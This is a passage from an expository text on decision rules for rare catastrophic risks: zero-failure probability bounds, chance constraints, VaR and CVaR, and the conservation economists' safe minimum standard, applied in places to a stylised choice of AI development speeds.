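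The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Suppose a new treatment has caused no deaths among 40 patients and an old one is known to kill 5%. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new treatment at 7.5%, and a doctor who treats that limit as an estimate would choose the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this kind of conservatism and recommends using Bayesian statistics to combine the record with everything else that is known. This method starts from a prior distribution over the unknown probability and updates it with data. But the choice of prior matters a lot when there are no failures. After 300 clean trials, two standard priors that are meant to be neutral give average estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

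The problem is extreme for some safety-critical software, which is required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted them to study whether anyone could show that software was so reliable. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years. In an earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, they had concluded that such requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

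Running two versions of a program, written by separate teams, reduces the probability of failure much less if the teams make some of the same mistakes. If each version fails once in 10,000 runs and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But if 1% of the failures come from a mistake that both teams made, the joint failure rate is about one in a million, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, question the assumption of independence and argue that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software, whether it has one version or several. Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508-3, a general standard for safety-related software, accepts some statistical methods, while the aviation standard DO-178C rejects them.

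Trials also have to resemble the event the cap covers. A society can take one of the four paths only once, and a test of one part of the technology is not a trial of the whole path.

### Small caps depend on the tail

A planner without millions of trials has to assume the shape of the distribution and extrapolate. This is fairly safe for a 5% cap, but for very small caps the assumed shape determines the answer. The table shows how much heating oil the company needs under three assumed distributions, each with a mean demand of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000. The fat-tailed curve is Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped.

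| Cap on the probability of a shortage | Normal curve | Fat-tailed curve | Any distribution with this mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 116,400 | 115,100 | 143,600 |
| 1% | 123,300 | 126,500 | 199,500 |
| 0.1% | 130,900 | 150,700 | 416,100 |
| One in a million | 147,500 | 394,000 | 10.1 million |

With a 5% cap on the probability of a shortage, the company needs slightly less oil under the fat-tailed curve than under the normal one, and with a 1% cap it needs 3% more. A few decades of winter records might easily fail to show which curve is right. Yet if the company assumes the normal curve and stocks 147,500 barrels to meet a cap of one in a million, but demand follows the fat-tailed curve, the probability of a shortage is about one in 780. According to the Stanford slides, a confidence level of 0.999 is meaningless unless the planner is sure about the tails.

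### Caps that must hold for every plausible distribution

An ambiguous chance constraint requires the cap to hold for every distribution in a stated set, so the planner doesn't have to pick one. In the last column of the table, for example, the set contains every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation, and the safety margin becomes √((1 − α) / α) standard deviations. This margin comes from a one-sided version of the inequality Roy used, Chebyshev's.

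The margin is large because the set includes some odd distributions. One is a climate in which demand is 98,995 barrels in 99% of winters and 199,499 in the other 1%. A planner who can rule out such cases can use a smaller margin. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a study of an electricity network with two wind farms, in which also assuming that the distribution of forecast errors has a single peak always lowered the cost of meeting the cap. When only the mean and variance are known, a cap on a single constraint is also easy to compute, sometimes easier than when the full distribution is specified. With joint constraints, the computation is generally hard.

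Another option is to start from a best estimate and allow for an error of a given size. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider the set of distributions in which no event is more than γ times as likely as in the best estimate. For small caps, this amounts to dividing the cap by γ. In the four-path example, a society that thinks its estimates could be too low by a factor of two must apply its 1% cap as if it were 0.5%. That rules out Slow, whose estimated risk is 1%, and leaves Stop, which provides 10 fewer units of benefit. If the factor is more than ten, Stop also exceeds the cap.

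*Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) also studies a much weaker, optimistic version, which is satisfied if the cap holds for at least one distribution in the set. With the risk ranges given earlier for Slow (0.5% to 2%) and Medium (1% to 9%), the pessimistic version of a 1% cap allows only Stop. The optimistic version also allows Slow and Medium, and the society chooses Medium for its 18 units of benefit, although Medium's risk could be as high as 9%.

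Shen and Jiang's set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the best estimate. This is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a very small cap, allowing for even a short distance can greatly increase the required stock. Suppose the company's best estimate is the normal curve and it allows for a distance of one barrel. At a 1% cap, this adds about 900 barrels to the required stock. At a cap of one in a million, it raises the required stock from 147,500 barrels to about 1.15 million, because moving one millionth of the probability by a million barrels is an average move of only one barrel.

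## The size of the loss: value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

A probability cap limits how often things go wrong, but not how badly. Under the heating-oil company's cap, a shortage of one barrel counts the same as a shortage of a million. Banks have long used a limit called value-at-risk, or VaR, that looks different but has the same gap. They fix a small probability, often 1%, and the VaR is the most they could lose outside that worst 1% of cases.

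### A probability cap in units of loss

For an uncertain loss X and a tail level α, VaR is the smallest amount z for which the probability of losing more than z is at most α. Finance writers usually quote the confidence level, 1 − α, so a 99% VaR has a tail level of 1%. Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, used 99% VaR over ten days to judge whether banks held enough capital.

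If a regulator requires a bank's VaR to be no more than c, the probability of losing more than c is at most α. Conversely, if that probability is at most α, VaR cannot be above c, because VaR is the smallest amount that losses exceed with probability at most α. A limit on VaR is therefore the same constraint as a probability cap, as Rockafellar (2007) shows in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. The 123,300 barrels that the oil company needed for a 1% cap are the VaR of demand at the 1% level, and Kataoka's floor is the wealth an investor has left after a loss equal to VaR.

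Rockafellar objects that the chosen probability doesn't show whether a violation would be an inconvenience or a disaster. Suppose a bank earns $10,000 by selling an option, a contract that obliges it to pay out if the market moves far enough. There is a 0.5% chance that the market does, in which case the bank loses $1 million. The bank's VaR at the 1% level is a gain of $10,000, because the loss has less than a 1% chance of happening. If the loss were $100 million instead, VaR would be the same, but the bank's average result would fall from a gain of about $5,000 to a loss of about $490,000.

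Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, remark that a trader may like that VaR leaves out the size of the largest losses, because he does not pay for them himself and can find another job if he is fired. The company's owner has to cover them and will probably want a measure that includes them.

### Averaging the worst cases

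Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. It is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) traces its spread from finance to engineering design and machine learning.

CVaR needs a careful definition when a single loss value has a substantial probability. Suppose a die decides the loss, from 1 to 6, and the tail level is 5/12. The worst 5/12 of cases are all the sixes, all the fives and half of the fours, so CVaR is (2 × 6 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 5.2. VaR is 4. Averaging every loss of 4 or more would give 5, and averaging every loss above 4 would give 5.5. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that such shortcuts can lose the mathematical properties that make CVaR attractive, while splitting the fours keeps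 them. The same care applies to a single catastrophe, because its whole probability falls on one loss value.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that makes CVaR easy to work with:

CVaR = the minimum, over all amounts c, of c + E[max(0, X − c)] / α.

Here E means the expected value. The variable c can be thought of as money held in reserve. Each unit of reserve costs 1, and each unit of loss that the reserve fails to cover costs 1/α. Adding a unit to the reserve saves P(X > c) / α on average, which is worth the cost as long as the probability of exceeding the reserve is greater than α. The total cost is therefore lowest when the reserve equals VaR, and that lowest cost is CVaR. With the die, c is 4, the average uncovered loss is (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5, and the total cost is again 4 + 0.5 / (5/12) = 5.2.

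The formula lets a computer choose the plan and the reserve together, without first finding VaR. If the loss is a convex function of the plan, the problem is convex and so easier to solve. If losses are linear, as in a portfolio, and the planner represents the uncertainty by a list of sampled cases, linear programming is enough. Rockafellar and Uryasev originally assumed that no single loss value has positive probability. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to losses of any kind.

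### What a coherent measure requires

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent:

- **Monotonicity:** if one option's loss is never larger than another's, its risk is not larger either.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two positions held together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
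- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss of some amount raises the risk by exactly that amount.

The familiar safety margin of a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean violates monotonicity. A free lottery ticket with one chance in ten of winning $100 has a mean loss of −$10 and a standard deviation of $30. Mean plus one standard deviation is $20, so the ticket counts as riskier than having nothing. Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four, and Rockafellar's broader definition of coherence drops it. Because positive homogeneity makes measured risk scale in proportion to the loss, someone who thinks the death of everyone is much more than twice as bad as the death of half of humanity would have to include that in the size of the loss.

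VaR satisfies every condition for coherence except subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR satisfies all four if the average loss is finite. Coherence is a standard for judging a single decision and does not guarantee that a plan will still look best when it is time to carry out its later steps.

### One catastrophe of a known size

Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss L with probability p, and otherwise nothing is lost. VaR is 0 while p is at most α and jumps to L once p is above α. CVaR is the average loss in the worst α of cases. If p is below α, those cases include every catastrophe and some cases with no loss, so CVaR is L × p / α. It rises in proportion to p until p reaches α, then stays at L.

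The table applies this to the four-path example, with L at 200 and the benefits left out.

| Path | Probability | Expected loss | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 1% | VaR at 10% | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow | 1% | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Medium | 3% | 6 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Fast | 10% | 20 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

At the 1% level, CVaR is the same for Slow, Medium and Fast, although Fast is ten times as likely as Slow to end in catastrophe. So a society has to set the tail level above the probabilities it wants to compare, or average CVaR over several levels. Rockafellar shows that such an average is also coherent. Averaging the two CVaR columns gives 11 for Stop, 110 for Slow, 130 for Medium and 200 for Fast.

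Now suppose the society requires CVaR to be no more than K, where K is smaller than L. The condition L × p / α ≤ K is the same as

p ≤ α × K / L.

This probability cap tightens as the catastrophe gets worse. With a tail level of 1% and K at 50, the cap is 0.25% when L is 200, 0.1% when L is 500 and 0.025% when L is 2,000. Stop meets the cap in the first two cases but not the third. Multiplying both sides of the condition by L gives p × L ≤ α × K, which limits expected loss to 0.5 in this example. The CVaR and expected-loss limits differ only for losses of K or less. A certain loss of 40 has a CVaR and an expected loss of 40, so it satisfies the CVaR limit of 50 but far exceeds the expected-loss limit of 0.5.

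A society can also subtract the benefits from the loss and choose the path with the lowest CVaR. The choice then depends on the tail level. At 100%, CVaR is the average, and the society chooses Medium, as it would by expected value. At 1% it chooses Stop, whose CVaR is 20, compared with 175 to 190 for the other three paths. At 0.1% it chooses Fast, because the worst 0.1% of cases are all catastrophes on every path, including Stop, and the paths differ only in their benefits. Maximin recommended Fast for the same reason. A small enough tail level therefore makes the rule ignore probability, even though lowering the level seems more cautious.

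### Extinction and losses without a finite average

To apply a CVaR limit to extinction, the decision maker has to say how large the loss L is, which a probability cap doesn't require. A tenfold disagreement about L becomes a tenfold disagreement about the probability cap that the limit implies. All four paths, including Stop, have some probability of extinction, so if L is infinite, they all have an infinite CVaR. None of them meets the limit, and CVaR can't rank them. VaR at the 1% level still allows Stop and Slow.

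CVaR is more useful for disasters that vary in size. Suppose a society caps the probability of any accident that kills at least a million people. A technology with a 0.5% chance of killing one million and another with a 0.5% chance of killing 5 billion look the same under the cap. Their CVaRs at the 1% level are 500,000 and 2.5 billion deaths.

Another difficulty is that CVaR can be infinite when extreme losses are not rare enough. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is 1/x for any x of at least 1, which is a Pareto distribution. A loss ten times as large is then only ten times as rare, so losses between 100 and 1,000 add as much to the average as losses between 10 and 100, and so on without end, making the average infinite. VaR at the 1% level is 100, but CVaR is infinite at every level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that coherent risk measures,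 and convex ones more generally, are not suitable for such losses.

 

Spreading such losses also makes them worse. If two people each face one independent loss of this kind, each has a 10% chance of losing more than 10. If they split both losses equally, that chance rises to 11.5%. Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proves that sharing raises the chance of exceeding every size of loss, so anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones should refuse to share. The economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had noticed a similar effect in 1972. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains that the opposite is true of normally distributed losses, for which VaR at any tail level up to 50% rewards diversification.

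Real losses have an upper limit, since a disaster cannot kill more people than there are. This makes CVaR finite, but its value depends on the limit. If one unit in the example stands for a million deaths, VaR at the 1% level is 100 million. CVaR is about 330 million if no disaster can kill more than a billion people, and about 540 million if the limit is 8 billion. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* shows that, at any fixed probability level, the penalty for spreading losses also remains if the upper limit is high enough.

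### Two developers under one cap

Because VaR is not subadditive, every company a regulator oversees can meet a cap while their combined risk exceeds it. Suppose two AI developers each have an independent 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both meet a 1% cap, and each has a VaR of 0 at that level. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, so society's VaR is L even though the developers' individual VaRs sum to 0.

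Ten independent developers, each with a 0.9% risk, would create a combined risk of 8.6% without any of them breaking the rule. The rule also rewards companies for splitting up and penalizes them for merging. A company with a 1.79% risk violates the cap, but it could comply by dividing into two independent companies with a 0.9% risk each, even though the total risk would stay the same.

A regulator who cares about the total must divide society's cap among the developers, as with the joint cap for the oil depots. When another developer enters, the others must give up part of their shares. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, complained that a firm cannot use VaR to allocate risk limits among its activities in this way. A firm can do this with a subadditive measure, because the total risk is never more than the sum of the individual risks, however they are related.

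In the example, suppose society limits CVaR to 50 at the 1% level, and the regulator gives each of the two developers a limit of 25. With L at 200, each may run a risk of 0.125%, and the total risk stays just below the 0.25% that society allows. But using CVaR does not solve the problem if the individual limits are too high. If the regulator allows each developer a CVaR of 180, both can still run a risk of 0.9%. Subadditivity guarantees only that total CVaR is at most 360, which is no protection when the largest possible loss is 200.

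### What the change from VaR to CVaR costs

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same tail level, so a limit on CVaR is always at least as strict as the same limit on VaR. If the oil company must keep its average shortage in the worst 1% of winters at zero or less, with surpluses counting against shortages, it needs about 126,700 barrels under a normal curve, compared with 123,300 under the VaR limit.

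Many planners use a CVaR limit only as a substitute for a probability cap that is hard to compute. Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Approximation to Value-at-Risk Constrained Programs*, note that the resulting plan usually takes less risk than the cap allows, and so gives up some benefit. They improve that plan in a series of steps, each about as hard as the original CVaR problem, until the cap is essentially used up or no better plan is available. The substitute works worst for an all-or-nothing catastrophe, where the loss is either zero or catastrophic. A VaR limit of zero at the 1% level then permits a catastrophe with any probability up to 1%, but a CVaR limit of zero permits none, because there are no gains to offset the loss.

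CVaR is also harder to estimate because it depends on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. If the oil company replaces the normal curve with the fat-tailed one, CVaR at the 1% level rises by about 8%, to 136,900 barrels, compared with 3% for VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail. They add that ignoring the tail, as VaR does, can be an advantage when estimates of it are poor.

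They also describe an experiment by Yamai and Yoshiba, who drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations each and compared how much the estimates varied. CVaR estimates varied more than VaR estimates at the same tail level. The gap was negligible for nearly normal losses and largest for fat-tailed ones, such as losses on a portfolio of loans that rarely default but tend to default together. Sarykalin and colleagues call the comparison flawed because, at the same level, the two measures describe different parts of the distribution. In one credit-risk example, CVaR at a tail level of 5% equals VaR at 1%, and they argue that a fair test would match levels in this way. The objection is reasonable, but matching the levels requires knowing the distribution, and there is no sample for a catastrophe that has never happened. A regulator then has to estimate both p and L by judgment. While p is below α,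 a tenfold error in either one changes CVaR by up to a factor of ten, whereas VaR stays at zero until p passes α.

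## The safe minimum standard in conservation

Conservation economists often cannot estimate how likely a loss is or how large it would be. The safe minimum standard, which the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in *Resource Conservation* (1952), was meant to work without either estimate. He wrote about renewable resources that recover from moderate use but may not from heavy use, such as animal and plant species, soils and groundwater basins. Each has a range of low levels, which he called the critical zone, where halting or reversing the decline would cost more than it is worth. A safe minimum standard keeps the resource above that zone.

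### Staying out of the critical zone

*Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) emphasises that Ciriacy-Wantrup meant economic irreversibility. A fish stock can become too expensive to restore long before restoring it becomes biologically impossible, and the point at which this happens depends on technology, what people want and their institutions. Nobody knows exactly where the critical zone begins, so a cautious society keeps the stock some distance above its best guess.

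He thought it impractical to set a single number for each resource and preferred to prescribe practices or conditions. For rivers, he suggested keeping enough dissolved oxygen in the water for fish to live. Officials could then protect a river without estimating the money value of clean water. Economists would still look for the cheapest way to meet the standard, much as a planner under a chance constraint looks for the best plan within the cap.

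Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the standard to cost little in most cases, if people rather than natural processes were causing the decline and society acted before the situation was desperate. Saving a species requires only a remnant population. He compared adopting the standard to buying fire insurance, which most homeowners do when the premium is small, without working out the odds of a fire.

### Bishop's game against nature

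Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied the safe minimum standard to extinction, where the loss is permanent and its size is hard to estimate. Some American states once paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later found useful for detecting bacterial toxins. When Bishop wrote, scientists had tested only about 2% of the world's flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine.

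Ciriacy-Wantrup had likened his standard to a solution in game theory, and Bishop developed the comparison. Society plays against nature, choosing whether to preserve a species before it learns whether the species will prove valuable, and without knowing how likely that is. Under the minimax-loss rule, which is maximin applied to losses, society makes the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest.

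Suppose that preserving a species costs $10 million and that the species holds the only cure for a disease that may appear in the future. Without the cure, the disease would cause a loss of $300 million, the figure Bishop uses in a hypothetical example. The table shows society's losses in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Disease never appears | Disease appears | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the species | 10 | 10 | 10 |
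| Let it die out | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The game favors preservation by a wide margin, but Bishop noticed that it would do so even if preservation cost $299,999,999, however unlikely the disease was. He argued that nobody lives that cautiously, since people drive cars and start businesses. The game also assumes that society knows the worst possible loss, although the reason for caution was that nobody can foresee what a species may be worth.

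He therefore kept Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard but added an exception. Under this rule, which a 1978 article made widely known, society adopts the safe minimum standard unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large. If preservation is cheap, both objections are much weaker, because a small cost is very likely to be less than the worst loss, even if nobody knows what that loss is.

Bishop's example was the California condor, of which about 50 remained. Its last major nesting area looked promising for oil, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped out the species. He estimated that protecting the bird meant giving up less than $3 million a year in development, or perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He considered this a small sacrifice but left the decision to society.

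### An equally plausible game that favours extinction

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, showed that the argument depends on how one sets up the game. Seidl and Tisdell call the two versions the insurance game and the lottery game. The table above shows an insurance game, because preserving the species protects society against a disease that may never come. In a lottery game, the disease is already here, but it is uncertain whether the species contains a cure. With the same figures, the losses in the lottery game are as follows.

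| Choice | Species contains a cure | Species contains no cure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the species | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Let it die out | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Minimax loss now recommends extinction, even if preservation costs only a dollar. The worst case is a disease without a cure. Preservation rules this out in the insurance game but not in the lottery game, where the cost of saving the species only makes the worst case slightly worse. The rule gives no weight to the chance of finding a cure, which exists only if the species survives. Maximin recommended the Fast path in the four-path example for the same reason.

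Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory cannot justify the safe minimum standard, however appealing the standard is. The economist Palmini replied in 1999 that society should instead minimise its largest regret, where regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. Society bears the $300 million loss from an incurable disease whatever it does, so that loss drops out of the comparison. In both games, the largest regret is then $10 million for preservation and $290 million for extinction.

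The regret rule also stops recommending preservation at a lower cost, once the cost exceeds half of the worst loss, or $150 million here. In the four-path example it recommends Stop, assuming that whatever would cause a catastrophe on a slower path would also cause one on a faster path. Stop's largest regret is the 25 units of benefit that Fast would have brought, while the largest regret on each of the other paths is at least 190 units. But the rule ignores probabilities too, so it would still recommend Stop if the extra risk on the Slow path were one in a billion. Seidl and Tisdell add that people can dispute the choice of game and of rule, and that the regret rule still requires estimates of costs and benefits that nobody has.

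### Farmer and Randall's moral agreement

The economists Michael Farmer and Alan Randall defended the standard without game theory. Bishop and Scott report in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* that Farmer and Randall examined three major schools of ethics in 1995 and found that all three support considering such a policy to protect future generations. In a 1998 paper, Farmer and Randall argued that citizens with different moral views would commonly include a safe minimum standard in the agreements they negotiated.

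People can accept the same safe minimum standard for different reasons. Someone who judges policies by total welfare may want it because the losses without it could be enormous. Someone who believes in duties to future generations may think that no generation has the right to use up a vital resource. Someone who sees morality as a fair bargain may think people would agree to the standard if they didn't know which generation they would belong to. They can all agree to protect the resource without settling which view is correct.

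The exception for intolerable costs fits naturally into such an agreement, since few people would accept unlimited sacrifice. Under Randall and Farmer's rule, society judges projects by their costs and benefits until one threatens to breach the standard. The standard then applies, and if its cost seems intolerable, people who want to relax it must first go through what Randall and Farmer call "a serious and searching decision process". The rule excludes trades that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count as gains, such as giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef.

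Many economists see no need for a safe minimum standard. They think cost-benefit analysis can include large losses and uncertainty directly, for instance by adding a value for keeping options open, and can leave fairness between generations to politicians. Seidl and Tisdell are sympathetic to setting standards by discussion but doubt that it will often produce agreement. People differ about facts, values and tolerance for risk, and agreement is harder to find between an oil company and a conservation group than among ethical theories. In practice, the final choice is often imposed on some of the people involved.

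### Deriving the standard from ordinary welfare

Farmer and Randall held that no single objective could produce both the standard and its exception. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, set out to show that maximising expected welfare sometimes can. In their model, a harmful quantity such as pollution causes no danger up to a threshold. Above the threshold there is a yearly probability of a permanent catastrophe, which starts at zero and rises as pollution builds up. Society wants to pollute more than it can while staying at the threshold, and holding back costs it K a year. A catastrophe would cost it A a year for ever. Their condition for stopping exactly at the threshold can be rearranged as

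A ≥ K × (1 + 2r(r + δ) / q).

Here r is the yearly discount rate, δ is the share of the pollution that disappears naturally each year, and q is the rate at which the yearly probability of catastrophe would start to rise if society crossed the threshold without restraining its pollution.

Suppose r is 3%, δ is 5%, and each year of unrestrained pollution adds one percentage point to the yearly probability of catastrophe. The standard is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost at least about 1.5 times as much per year as the standard does. If each year adds only 0.1 points, the catastrophe has to cost 5.8 times as much. If the probability rises so gradually that q is zero, no finite loss justifies the standard, and society should accept some risk.

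A regulator doesn't need exact values of A and q to use this result. If the lowest plausible values satisfy the condition, so do all higher values, and the standard is the best policy. The formula also defines the exit, because K is too high when the condition fails. But the regulator still has to put a minimum value on the catastrophe, which Ciriacy-Wantrup's approach was meant to avoid.

The result also relies on a sharp and known threshold. Margolis and Nævdal suggest that when its location is uncertain, the regulator can start from the lowest possible location. That works if the danger may well begin there. But if the threshold could lie anywhere within a range, with no location especially likely, the probability of catastrophe rises gradually from the bottom of the range. Then q is zero at the bottom, and going somewhat further is optimal in the model. So uncertainty about the threshold,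 which was Ciriacy-Wantrup's main reason for caution, can weaken the welfare argument for stopping early.

### Endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers

Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, found the US Endangered Species Act consistent with the rule. The government lists a species as endangered without studying the economic consequences, but it must assess them when it designates critical habitat, the areas with the features a species needs to survive and recover. It may then exclude an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it. The Act therefore protects species by default, but high costs can be a reason to reduce that protection.

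Two case studies covered four endangered fishes in the Colorado River basin and two in the much smaller Virgin River area of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. *The Endangered Species Act and Critical Habitat Designation* (Watts, Noonan and colleagues, 1997) describes the method. Biologists worked out what the fish needed, and the researchers estimated how meeting those needs would change water use by farms, cities, power stations and boating companies. The researchers then used models of the regional economies to trace the effects on other industries, and compared the results with a future in which nobody protected the fish.

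Colorado River fish need high water in spring to breed, so dams would have to release more water then and less in the autumn, which would reduce the value of the electricity they generate. Limits on water use upstream would also leave more water for farms in California. The table gives the estimated effects on total output over the whole period, discounted at 3% a year.

| Area and scenario | Period | Change in output |
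|---|---|---|
| Colorado basin, all seven states | 1995–2020 | +$129.4 million |
| California only | 1995–2020 | +$335.0 million |
| New Mexico only | 1995–2020 | −$245.5 million |
| Virgin River, building water projects earlier | 1995–2040 | −$59.8 million |
| Virgin River, mainly saving water | 1995–2040 | −$20.9 million |

These amounts are small for economies of this size. The Colorado basin states produced about $1.3 trillion a year and the Virgin River region $28 billion. The Virgin River amounts include only half the cost of protecting the fish, because the researchers attributed the other half to the earlier decision to list them. Doubling the amounts makes little difference.

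The gain for the Colorado basin comes partly from how the researchers measured it. Building power stations to replace the lost electricity counts as extra output, even if it takes workers and equipment away from other projects. A separate model that estimated benefits to consumers and producers gave a national gain of $1.55 million if construction used idle capacity and a loss of $3.09 million if it did not. Watts and colleagues say their data and models are not precise enough to distinguish the percentage effects from zero.

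The regional totals also do not show who pays, and a cost that is trivial for seven states may be very large for one community. Much of New Mexico's loss would come from farming, since protecting the fish could stop the Navajo Tribe from expanding an irrigation project near Farmington. Berrens, McKee and Farmer (1999), in *Incorporating distributional considerations in the safe minimum standard approach*, argue that the distribution of costs should count in deciding whether they are intolerable.

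### Is "unacceptably large" an empty phrase?

Critics can object that the exception for unacceptable costs undermines the standard. If society decides which costs are unacceptable by comparing them with benefits, the standard is just cost-benefit analysis. If society decides in some other way, the standard leaves that method undefined. Margolis and Nævdal make a version of this objection, arguing that there is no way to determine exactly how high a cost society ought to tolerate.

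The phrase has some content, because it changes decisions when the measured benefits of preservation fall short of the costs. In one of Bishop's illustrations, protecting the condor from drilling costs $1 million a year more than its measurable benefits, such as recreation. An analyst who counts only what can be measured would allow the drilling. The safe minimum standard would protect the condor unless someone persuades the public that $1 million a year is too much. This shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to drill.

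The rule gives much less guidance about larger sums. Two governments could both accept it, face a cost of $50 million a year, and reach opposite decisions without misapplying it. The case studies don't help locate the cost limit, because the total costs were so low that almost any limit would have allowed protection.

Comparing costs with the size of the economy doesn't solve the problem either. Bishop and Scott discuss an estimate by the economists Simpson and Craft that the extinction of a quarter of all species would cost drug research about $111 billion, or 0.01% of projected world output. They reply that the estimate covers only drugs, and that a percentage of world output is a poor measure of harm, since an earthquake that ruins one region barely changes global output. Their objection to percentages is fair, but it applies equally to Bishop's comparison with chewing gum and to the tiny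 percentages in the river studies.

Small costs for each species also add up. Bishop cites an estimate that 2,000 American plants faced extinction. If each cost $3 million a year to save, the total would be $6 billion a year. Bishop thought the condor was unusual in living on land with oil under it, so the real total would probably be much lower. But a rule applied to one species at a time doesn't limit the total cost, just as separate probability caps on several dangers don't limit their combined risk.

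The phrase is more useful when a procedure goes with it. Bishop and Scott describe the standard as a soft constraint: economists assume that society will protect the species, work out the cheapest way to do it, and tell the public what it would cost. The public then decides whether the cost is too high. This makes the decision open and deliberate, but its quality depends on who takes part, and future generations cannot take part.

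### How the standard differs from a probability cap

Applying a probability cap requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, and there may be no reasonable way to make one for an obscure species. Bishop and Scott give the example of a dam that may cool a river enough to stop a fish from spawning there, although the fish might find new spawning grounds downstream. Someone who knows nothing more might treat extinction and survival as equally likely and put the probability of extinction at one half. But if survival in the old grounds and survival in the new ones count as separate outcomes, the same reasoning gives one third. A 40% cap would forbid the dam under the first estimate and allow it under the second. The safe minimum standard avoids this problem because it requires only that the river stay warm enough for the fish.

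Officials can also check a physical standard directly, by counting birds or measuring a river's temperature, whereas they can't observe a probability of extinction. Choosing the level is difficult because no population is completely safe. Bishop and Scott concede that in practice the standard means keeping enough animals and habitat to make survival very likely. A biologist deciding whether 200 condors are enough must therefore have some acceptable risk in mind, so the standard amounts to a probability cap that officials enforce by counting birds.

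A more basic difference is that Bishop's rule has an exit. If every option exceeds a strict cap, the cap rules them all out and provides no way to choose among them. Bishop's rule always leaves a choice, because society can drop the standard if it decides that protection costs too much. A similar exit could serve as a fallback if no path for AI met a cap. But an exit that is always available weakens the protection, especially if the people who decide when to use it would also bear the cost of keeping the standard.

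## The price of disaster that a cap implies

Under Bishop's version of the safe minimum standard, society decides openly whether protection costs too much. A strict probability cap omits that decision, but a society that follows one still gives up benefits to make a disaster less likely. Dividing those benefits by the reduction in probability gives an implied price of disaster, even if nobody chose that price.

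### Deriving the shadow price

Suppose a society can develop a technology at any speed x. Going faster raises both the benefit B(x) and the probability of disaster p(x). The society wants the largest benefit it can get while keeping p(x) at or below α.

If it would go faster without the cap, the best permitted speed is the one at which p(x) equals α. Going slightly faster would then add benefit at the rate B′(x) and probability at the rate p′(x). The ratio

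λ = B′(x) / p′(x)

is the shadow price, the benefit gained by loosening the cap slightly, divided by the added probability of disaster. A society that maximised expected value and put the loss from a disaster at L would choose the speed at which B′(x) = L × p′(x). That is the same speed if L equals λ, so in this decision the capped society acts as if a disaster cost λ.

When a plan involves several choices, such as speed and the amount of testing, the ratio of added benefit to added probability of disaster must be the same for each. Otherwise the society could take a little more risk where it brings the most benefit and a little less where it brings the least, and so gain benefit at the same total probability of disaster.

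A cap implies a price of zero if it rules out no plan that would otherwise be chosen. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, a limit on average tail losses can push the probability of catastrophe below a separate cap, so that cap doesn't affect the plan.

When there are only a few options, a cap implies a range of prices for a catastrophe. In the four-path example, a society that obeys a 1% cap picks Slow over Medium. It gives up 8 units of benefit to avoid 2 percentage points of risk, which is worthwhile in expected value only if a catastrophe costs at least 8 / 0.02, or 400 units, twice the 200 assumed in the example. The society also picks Slow over Stop, accepting 0.9 percentage points of risk to gain 10 units, so the implied price is at most 10 / 0.009, or about 1,111 units. The table shows the best path at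 each price.

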